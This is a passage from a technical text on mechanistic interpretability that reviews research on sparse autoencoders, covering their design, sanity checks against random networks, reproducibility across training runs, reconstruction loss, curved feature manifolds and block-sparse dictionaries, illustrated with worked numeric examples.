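All these interventions begin with a proposed variable. Another approach is to push an activation in various directions and see whether the network responds differently to some of them, without needing to know what they represent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, derive a prediction from superposition. Features that are not at right angles interfere with one another, so a network that computes with them needs to suppress small accidental mixtures while still responding to features. Such a network should be more sensitive to a push along one feature direction than to an equally large push spread across two.

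They tested this mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They turned an early activation towards a chosen direction, kept its length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small turns had almost no effect, but the effect grew quickly beyond a certain angle. In an example with directions for gender and wealth, turning towards either one usually had more effect than turning towards a random direction. But a direction can have a large effect without being a feature, so the main test compares pairs of directions with their mixtures.

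Let *A* and *B* be the sizes of the push needed to reach a fixed effect along each direction alone. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts along the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent *p* in

(*a*/*A*)^*p* + (*b*/*B*)^*p* = 1.

If *p* is 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, only the total size of the push matters, so a mixture works as well as either direction alone. If *p* is higher, the mixture needs a larger push to have the same effect. Superposition would also require more favoured directions than the space has dimensions, which is impossible when *p* is 2.

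| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Median *p* |
|---|---|
| Average difference between prompts with contrasting concepts | 2.30 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.16 |
| Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation in the activations | 1.97 |

The concept directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, and turning them gradually towards random directions brought the exponent down to about 2. But the preference is small. With equally sensitive directions and an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture needs a push only about 5 percent larger than a single direction, compared with 41 percent larger if each direction had its own independent threshold.

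Imperfect estimates of the features may partly explain the small difference. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along moderately misaligned ones. When they made early attempts to find features by searching for high exponents, some of the resulting directions did not otherwise behave like features. A high exponent therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a feature direction. Another possible explanation, which does not require fixed feature directions, is that ordinary activations lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers move slightly disturbed activations back towards it.

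## Learning a dictionary of features without labels

Probing and patching both start with a variable that a researcher has proposed. Finding the linear code for the Othello board, for example, depended on someone thinking to relabel the board as mine and yours. Dictionary learning instead searches a large collection of activations for directions that can rebuild them, and people work out afterwards what the directions mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the method to sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field used in 1996 to explain how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. For language models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

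### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation *h*, the encoder computes

*z* = σ(W_enc *h* + *b*_enc),

and the decoder computes the reconstruction

*ĥ* = W_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

Each entry of *z* is the value of one latent, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. In the basic design, σ is ReLU, and training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the average of

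|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second charges for every active latent in proportion to its value. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could shrink all the latents and lengthen their directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

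For example, suppose an SAE has three latents, and its encoder and decoder both use the cat, happy and question directions. For the happy-cat activation, (0.4, 2.2), the encoder's weighted sums are 2, 1 and 0.4. The 0.4 is interference, because the text is not a question. If the encoder adds a constant of −0.5 to each sum, ReLU gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The question latent is correctly off, but the other two are too small, so the reconstruction is (0.5, 1.5) instead of (0.4, 2.2).

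Other designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so with a threshold of 0.5 the latents are 2, 1 and 0 and the reconstruction is exact. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and needs no penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of activations, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

The number of latents is the SAE's width. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries. Between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time. A wider SAE can have latents for more specific features. Allowing more active latents reduces the reconstruction error but lengthens the description of each activation.

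Researchers train an SAE without specifying which concepts it should learn. People, or more often language models, describe each latent only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most. This seems to avoid the preconceptions that made the first Othello probes misleading, but the researchers' choices of training text, layer, width and design still affect which latents they find.

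### What the method assumes

An SAE needs no labels, but it makes strong assumptions about format:

- A feature has a single non-negative value, which scales a fixed direction.
- The activation is the sum of its active features.
- Only a few features are active on any one input.
- A weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear step is enough to tell which features are active.

None of these assumptions concerns what the network does next. The SAE sees only activations, whereas the format of a representation depends on the operations that read it. (Related tools called transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, go some way towards including those operations.)

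Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make the theoretical case for the method in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They argue that, under idealised conditions, a network trained to classify its inputs must represent, up to a linear transformation, the variables that generated those inputs. If those variables are sparse, compressed sensing gives conditions for recovering them even though they outnumber the dimensions of the representation. As evidence that representations combine by addition, they added a vision model's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the model's vector for a picture of both, and the same held for photographs of a dog and a cat.

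They also review older tests in which people found sparse codes easier to interpret. In a word intrusion test, people see several words that score highly on one dimension of a set of word vectors, plus one that does not, and must pick out the one that doesn't belong. Faruqui and colleagues found in 2015 that accuracy rose from 57 to 71 percent when they replaced the original vectors with sparse ones. In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, a similar change raised it from 46 to 92 percent. These results show that sparse coding helps people interpret vectors, but the tests did not measure what any network computed with those vectors.

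The guarantees also depend on conditions that language may not meet. Costa and Tolooshams note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) that classical recovery theorems typically assume that features occur independently and that their directions overlap little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

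Costa and Tolooshams also show that the encoder's design affects the angles between latents. If the encoder uses the same unit-length directions as the decoder and adds no constant, encoding the SAE's reconstruction gives back the same latent values only if latents that are active together are at right angles. Training therefore pushes them apart. An encoder with its own directions lets them overlap, so the angle between two latents is partly a property of the SAE.

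### Each design suits a different geometry

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which arrangements of concepts each design can find. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent switches on for every activation on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK, only the latents with the highest values switch on, and whether a latent is among them depends mostly on the angle of the activation. TopK can therefore isolate some concepts that no flat boundary could, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

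They tested this on artificial data in two dimensions, where each concept was a cluster of points and some clusters were closer to the origin than others. A latent that detects a cluster near the origin may also fire for one further out, just as a single neuron cannot detect August alone when the months lie in order along one direction. They measured each latent by its F1 score, which is 1 if the latent fires for every point in a cluster and for no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than about 0.5 on a cluster that a straight line could not separate.

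In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20 percent of the cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to each cluster, and their error mostly stayed below 20 percent.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from learned example points and lets the number of active latents vary. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. They also did best on ten classes of photograph in a vision model. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into several overly specialised latents. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example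 of fitting a design to the data and do not claim it is best in general.

These results are good evidence that two SAEs with similar errors can find different things in the same activations. They are weaker evidence about which SAE finds native features, because the tests gave higher scores to latents that matched clusters of mutually exclusive inputs. In the network that sorts post, the four bins are such clusters, although the output step reads only two variables.

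### Blue squares and red circles

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still divide them into different features than the network does. For example, suppose a layer stores colour in its first entry, with 1 for blue and −1 for red, and shape in its second, with 1 for square and −1 for circle. A blue square is then (1, 1) and a red circle is (−1, −1). Some later neurons read the colour, others read the shape, and none reads a combination. All four kinds of object are equally common.

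Suppose we train an SAE with four latents and set the decoder's constant to zero for simplicity. One possible dictionary has latents for blue, red, square and circle, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These directions match what the later neurons read. Another has a latent for each kind of object, with directions along the diagonals, such as (1, 1)/√2 for a blue square. Both dictionaries can rebuild all four activations exactly.

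The first dictionary describes a blue square with two latents of value 1, so the values add up to 2. The second uses one latent of value √2, or about 1.41. The penalty makes every active latent slightly smaller than these values. The table gives the total loss when the latents take the values that minimize it.

| Dictionary | Active latents per object | Loss with λ = 0.1 | Loss with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
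| Blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 0.195 | 1.50 |
| Blue square, blue circle, red square, red circle | 1 | 0.139 | 1.16 |

No value of λ favours the first dictionary. Its loss is 2λ − λ²/2 (up to λ = 2, where its latents switch off), and the second dictionary's loss is √2λ − λ²/4. The second loss is lower for every λ above zero until about 2.83, beyond which all latents in both SAEs are off. When λ is zero, the two dictionaries tie, along with many others. TopK has the same problem. If *k* is 1, only the second dictionary can rebuild the activation, and if *k* is 2, both can, so neither setting favours the first.

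A narrower SAE might do better. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 separate values, so an SAE with 20 latents can't give each combination its own latent. An SAE with 100 latents could, though, and nobody knows in advance how many variables a real layer holds. Real SAEs probably learn a mixture of separate values and combinations, because combinations of many variables soon outnumber the latents in even a very large dictionary.

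The difference between the dictionaries matters on new inputs. Suppose the training data contained no red circles, and the SAE learned latents only for the other three objects. For a red circle, the encoder's weighted sums are −√2, 0 and 0, so every latent is off and the reconstruction is zero. The network's own neurons would still respond correctly to red and to circle. Anyone using the SAE to monitor the network would therefore miss an object that the network handles correctly.

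If later neurons did read the four combinations separately, the activations and the SAE could be exactly the same, so we cannot tell from the SAE's latents which of the two networks we have. Some neurons in a layer might also read "blue" while others read "blue square". No SAE could then give all these features their full values, because the sum would count the blue square more than once.

Something similar happens in real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier work on "feature absorption", in which a latent for words starting with L may stay off for "lion" because a latent for that word is already active. The paper also mentions a possible partial remedy: training a second SAE on the latents of the first, which can break those latents into more specific parts. In the example, the second SAE could in principle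 recover blue and square from the direction for blue squares.

Some researchers reply that such latents are still useful for analysis, as the class of foreign parcels was in the sorting network. This is a fair defence, but it depends on checking that the network treats all blue squares alike. It also gives no reason to expect the classes to cover unfamiliar combinations.

### Latents from untrained networks

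One way to test whether latents reflect what a network has learned is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the models as they were before training.

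One language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, and the latent's score measured how well a model could use that description to judge which marked words had activated the latent. For the largest Pythia, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The trained network had a clearer advantage in small models. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

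Even a random network preserves information about which word it is processing, and a latent that fires for a single word is easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired for a wider variety of words, while in random networks they still fired for only one or a few. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be describing a random network faithfully, since preserving the structure of the input is a simple computation. They conclude that good description scores alone do not show that an SAE has found learned features, and they recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline.

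The result rules out using ease of description as a test for native features, because a latent from a random network can get a good description even though no part of that network has learned to read a word from the latent's direction. It does not show that latents from trained networks are artefacts. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

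### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first checked whether SAEs could find features known to be present. They made artificial activation vectors with 100 entries by summing random directions from a set of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right width and sparsity for this data.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

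This was a hard test because, with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference in a reading of one feature is typically almost half as large as the feature itself. But TopK's success in the easier version shows that the features could be found. The results don't contradict the theorem of Peng and colleagues that a sufficiently sparse dictionary is in a sense unique, because the theorem is about exact descriptions and these SAEs left about 30 percent of the variance unexplained.

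For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three versions in which part of the SAE was random:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder may adjust each direction, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random reading directions, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

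The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The editing test swaps latents between two cities to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
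| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen latents were also nearly as easy to describe as the normal ones (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use these measures to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They call this a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

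The results only partly support the criticism. No single random version matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models and layers in the study, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing straight along a given feature, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. The fully frozen decoder's probing score is stronger evidence. With more than 70,000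 random directions and a trained encoder, some latent is likely to track almost any broad concept.

### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE found the variables that a network uses, one might expect two SAEs trained on the same activations to find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

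Two training runs of an SAE with about 32,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 percent. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run, and some of these had clear descriptions, such as definite articles in legal language. Runs shared fewer latents when the SAEs were wider and more when they were trained longer, and ReLU SAEs shared more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

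Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. The figure may be higher because the dictionary was narrower and the model and activations were different. They also compared only decoder directions.

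Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Fragments of words appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones. The unstable latents of different runs spanned similar subspaces, so the runs may have divided the same region differently. This could happen if the region contains a curved feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how latents can mark separate points along a curve, and nothing fixes which points they mark.

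Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these explained about as much variance as ordinary SAEs and were competitive on standard tests. Researchers can therefore get a reproducible dictionary with little loss of quality, but they must first train several SAEs.

Training on more data also helps, but the usual measures of quality barely show it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, increasing the sample from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised the share of latents that closely matched the reference from 2 to 29 percent for BatchTopK and from 28 to 47 percent for ReLU. The reconstructions were already close to the reference's with far less data.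 Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if, among other conditions, a single dictionary is best and training finds it.

Different runs can agree perfectly on latents that are not native. In the colour-and-shape example, every successful run would find the same four latents for blue squares, blue circles, red squares and red circles. Disagreement is more informative, because a latent that depends on the random starting weights is unlikely to be a primitive of the network's computation.

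### Concepts and functions

The texts that activate a latent show what it responds to, but its effect on the output may be quite different. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly track patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the effects on output using SAEs with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. They removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded how the next-token scores changed. They used the SAE's full reconstruction as the baseline to exclude the SAE's own errors.

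They compared two kinds of latent, named after programming concepts. Value-like latents carry a stable piece of information, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the context supplies, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. They selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents for the city task, depending on the SAE's design, and only four or five for the copying task. The two groups did not overlap. The counts are not directly comparable because the selection methods differed.

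Removing a latent rarely changed the scores in the same direction in every context. For value-like latents, the changes more often lay in a space of a few dimensions, while for pointer-like latents they were mostly scattered. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a latent can be easy to interpret and affect the output without being a reliable way to steer the model.

Scattered effects on the output are not evidence against a latent being native. If a later operation uses the latent as an instruction to copy the word that came next, the effect on the output should depend on which word that is. Testing such a latent would require checking whether it changes the copying itself, which a fixed direction in the output scores cannot show.

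### What the model loses

A dictionary can describe only what its reconstruction preserves. To measure the loss, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs and see how much worse it predicts text. One common measure is "loss recovered", which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines as

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

Here L is the average prediction loss, first with the activation set to zero, then with the reconstruction, then with the original activation. Setting a whole layer to zero ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor SAE gets a high score.

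*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much inserting one SAE raised the loss in each of nine models. The increase ranged from 0.08 nats, in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, to 0.24 nats, in Pythia-6.9B. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.09 nats, which means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by about 9 percent.

The Pythia results allow a rough conversion from loss to training compute. All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. Adding an SAE to Pythia-6.9B raised its loss from 2.97 to 3.20, close to the 3.19 of Pythia-1.4B without an SAE. By this comparison, Pythia-6.9B with its SAE performed like a model trained with about one fifth of the compute. A similar interpolation suggests that Pythia-1.4B with its SAE performed like a model trained with roughly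 half to three quarters of the compute.

The loss-recovered score would not show this. If setting the activation to zero left Pythia-6.9B guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8, and the SAE would score 97 percent. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a worse, earlier estimate from Gao and colleagues, who found that reconstruction errors could degrade performance to the level of a model with 10 percent of the pretraining compute. These figures are for a single SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers may require several SAEs at once.

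Part of the increase in loss from inserting an SAE may be easy to avoid. In Qwen-2.5-7B, letting the single direction of greatest variation bypass the SAE reduced the increase by 44 percent, from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other eight models, the reduction was at most 11 percent. *Prisma* (2025) found that inserting SAEs at several layers of the vision models CLIP and DINO improved performance, and suggests that the SAEs were removing noise. However, SAEs trained on the vectors for individual image patches in CLIP brought no significant improvement.

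## Features that are curves or surfaces instead of directions

An SAE latent has one direction and one value. That is enough to represent how strongly a text is about cats, but a network that represents the months as points on a circle needs two directions to specify a month's position. Methods that look for directions will still return them, and these directions will often pass the usual tests, as the twelve probes for single months did. An SAE can also reconstruct the circle from a handful of latents.

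Some signs indicate that a feature is a curve. If the months lie on a circle, their twelve probe directions should lie close to a single plane, whereas the directions for twelve separate features could span up to twelve dimensions. The latents that respond to a curve switch on and off in sequence as the concept's value changes. Steering in a straight line from one value to another may skip the values in between.

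### Features that do not split into directions

A plane may hold one two-dimensional feature or just two separate directions. To tell these cases apart, Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which are independent, and dog breeds, which each have their own direction and are never active together.

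A circle of months cannot be split into two independent features, or into two features that are never active together. Its coordinates are the cosine and sine of the month's angle. They are not independent, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1, and they are active together because both are nonzero for most months. Real data never meet either definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate feature came to splitting in either way.

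Engels et al. (2024) looked for multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by a score for how hard each is to split into simpler features. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

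"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether the circles that represent days of the week affect a model's answers to prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". It moves the weekday token's activation to another day's position in the circle's plane and replaces everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane therefore represents the day in a form that later layers can use. The experiment does not show that those layers use the order of the days around the circle.

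### Adding up manifolds

In a later paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues report more such shapes: curves for ages and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue running around the bowl. They call these shapes manifolds, a mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, but concede that the word is "partly hope".

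They propose a model of activations called an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation is the sum

*h* = *m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₛ,

where each *m* is a point on a different low-dimensional manifold and only a few of the many manifolds are active at once. If every manifold is a ray, each point is a non-negative number *z* times a fixed direction *d*, and the sum becomes *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, as in the linear representation hypothesis. That hypothesis is therefore the special case in which all the manifolds are rays. A text that mentions a month and is also happy might have the activation

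*h* = cos θ *u* + sin θ *v* + *zw*,

where θ is the month's angle, *u* and *v* span the plane of the circle, and *w* is the happy direction. The two features still add, although the month needs two dimensions.

The model is informative only if the manifolds have few dimensions, because a single complicated enough surface could describe all the activations. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a surface on which a language model represents its estimates of the mean and spread of a series of numbers. This surface is not simply the sum of a curve for the mean and a curve for the spread. One can still treat it as a single two-dimensional feature, but then the mean and the spread are not separate features that add.

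### A circle in four pieces

Put the months on a circle of radius 1, 30 degrees apart, with December at 0 degrees and August at 240. Suppose that an SAE has four latents for this circle, which point at March, June, September and December. Each latent's value is the projection of the activation onto its direction, or zero if the projection is negative. The March latent is off in the second half of the year, and the other three take these values:

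| Month | June latent | September latent | December latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| July | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| August | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| November | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| December | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is exact. For example, August's position, (−0.5, −0.87), is 0.5 times the June direction, (−1, 0), plus 0.87 times the September direction, (0, −1).

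Someone who labels the latents one at a time will see that the September latent responds most to September, then to August and October, and may call it "early autumn". They might wrongly conclude that the model has one feature per season, that it treats August as partly an autumn month, and that it has no representation of August itself. An SAE whose latents pointed at January, April, July and October would have the same loss, but its labels would suggest a different set of seasons.

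Steering with the latent would also work poorly. Raising the September latent from 0.87 to 2 on a text about August moves the activation to (−0.5, −2). That point is at an angle of 256 degrees, about halfway between August and September, and is about twice as far from the centre as any month.

The SAE's loss encourages even finer pieces. The active values add up to 1.24 on average over the twelve months with four latents, but only to 1 when each month has its own latent, so a small sparsity penalty favours twelve latents. The encoder can keep the neighbouring latents off by using large weights and a negative constant. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points all around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as latents were added, until dozens shared the circle.

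They worry that common manifolds could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is unclear whether this happens in practice. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding latents soon stopped helping. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 also vary in radius, which reflects the feature's intensity, so the problem may be milder in real models.

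### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it to within a small error. The number of latents in the group can't exceed the dimension of the subspace containing the manifold, which is two for a circle. The four latents in the example don't meet this definition, because each quarter of the circle uses a different pair.

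Bhalla and colleagues use the term "tiling" for cases where each latent covers only part of a manifold, and they distinguish two forms. In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents, such as a separate latent for each month. In dilution, the groups of active latents overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They prove that an idealised sparse decoder captures a manifold in *k* dimensions if *k* latents span its subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the cosine between any two latents is below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, *k* is 2, so the limit is 1/3. If eight latents are spaced evenly around a circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0.71, so the guarantee does not apply to a dictionary that already tiles the circle.

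To see what SAEs do in practice, researchers built 128-dimensional artificial activations from 48 known manifolds (six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments). They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many were active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, they shattered the manifolds, and with more, they diluted them.

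Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, and analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. None of the designs captured the manifolds compactly. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents well beyond the manifold's number of dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. On the curve for years, many latents responded to the last digit and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

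Bhalla and colleagues treat such latents as fragments of a smooth curve, but splitting the curve is a fault only if the network uses the whole curve. This model adds numbers using circles with periods such as 10, so a latent for the last digit may be closer than the curve to what some later layers use.

### Finding the group a latent belongs to

If an SAE has tiled a manifold with latents, researchers can try to reassemble the manifold by grouping the latents that belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions. This method can miss latents that belong together, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents that capture a manifold may be at right angles to each other.

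Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which latents are active together. They record each latent as +1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. In this model, the probability of a pattern *s* is proportional to

exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

Each *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active, and each *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents are linked after controlling for all the others. Links are positive between latents that jointly capture a manifold and strongly negative between latents that shatter one, because each of those is off when another is on. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links.

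In a very small test, Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three groups most clearly. The similarity of decoder directions did not recover the groups. When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found an unfamiliar one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the links less clear.

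### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another option is to build the dictionary from small subspaces. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks that switch on or off together. Each block has a vector of values, one per direction, which may be negative. The vector's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position on the manifold. For example, a block with two directions can store the months as points on a circle, with August at (−0.5, −0.87). The vector has length 1 for every month, so the same block is on for all of them.

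Two of the three versions keep the *k* blocks with the longest vectors. One of these has an independent encoder and decoder, while the other uses the same directions for both, with those in each block at right angles to each other. The third version penalizes the vectors' lengths instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks.

On artificial sums of known manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary SAE. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks also gave a shorter description of the activations. Much of the saving comes from using fewer bits to specify which parts are active. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks used about three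 dimensions on average even when allowed up to 16.

Fel and colleagues also studied InceptionV1, an older vision model with a well-known family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. Each SAE latent covers only some of the orientations, but a single block covered them all. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many latents are an artefact of the SAE. They may be right about the latents, but the network itself has separate neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations and apply their nonlinear function separately. Finding a block that describes these neurons compactly does not show whether the next layer uses them individually or as a whole.

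Most of this work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, so an outside test is useful. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved, and gave the method favourable settings. The table shows the average share of variance recovered, first when features occurred independently and then when some tended to occur together. Two rows show results for statistical methods that group an SAE's latents after training.

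| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by principal components | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks clearly did better, but their advantage over grouped latents was modest when features were independent. Some manifolds were still split, usually between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. When Jerpelea and Ananthram stopped overlapping blocks from being active together, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90. In the real vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were spread over several blocks.

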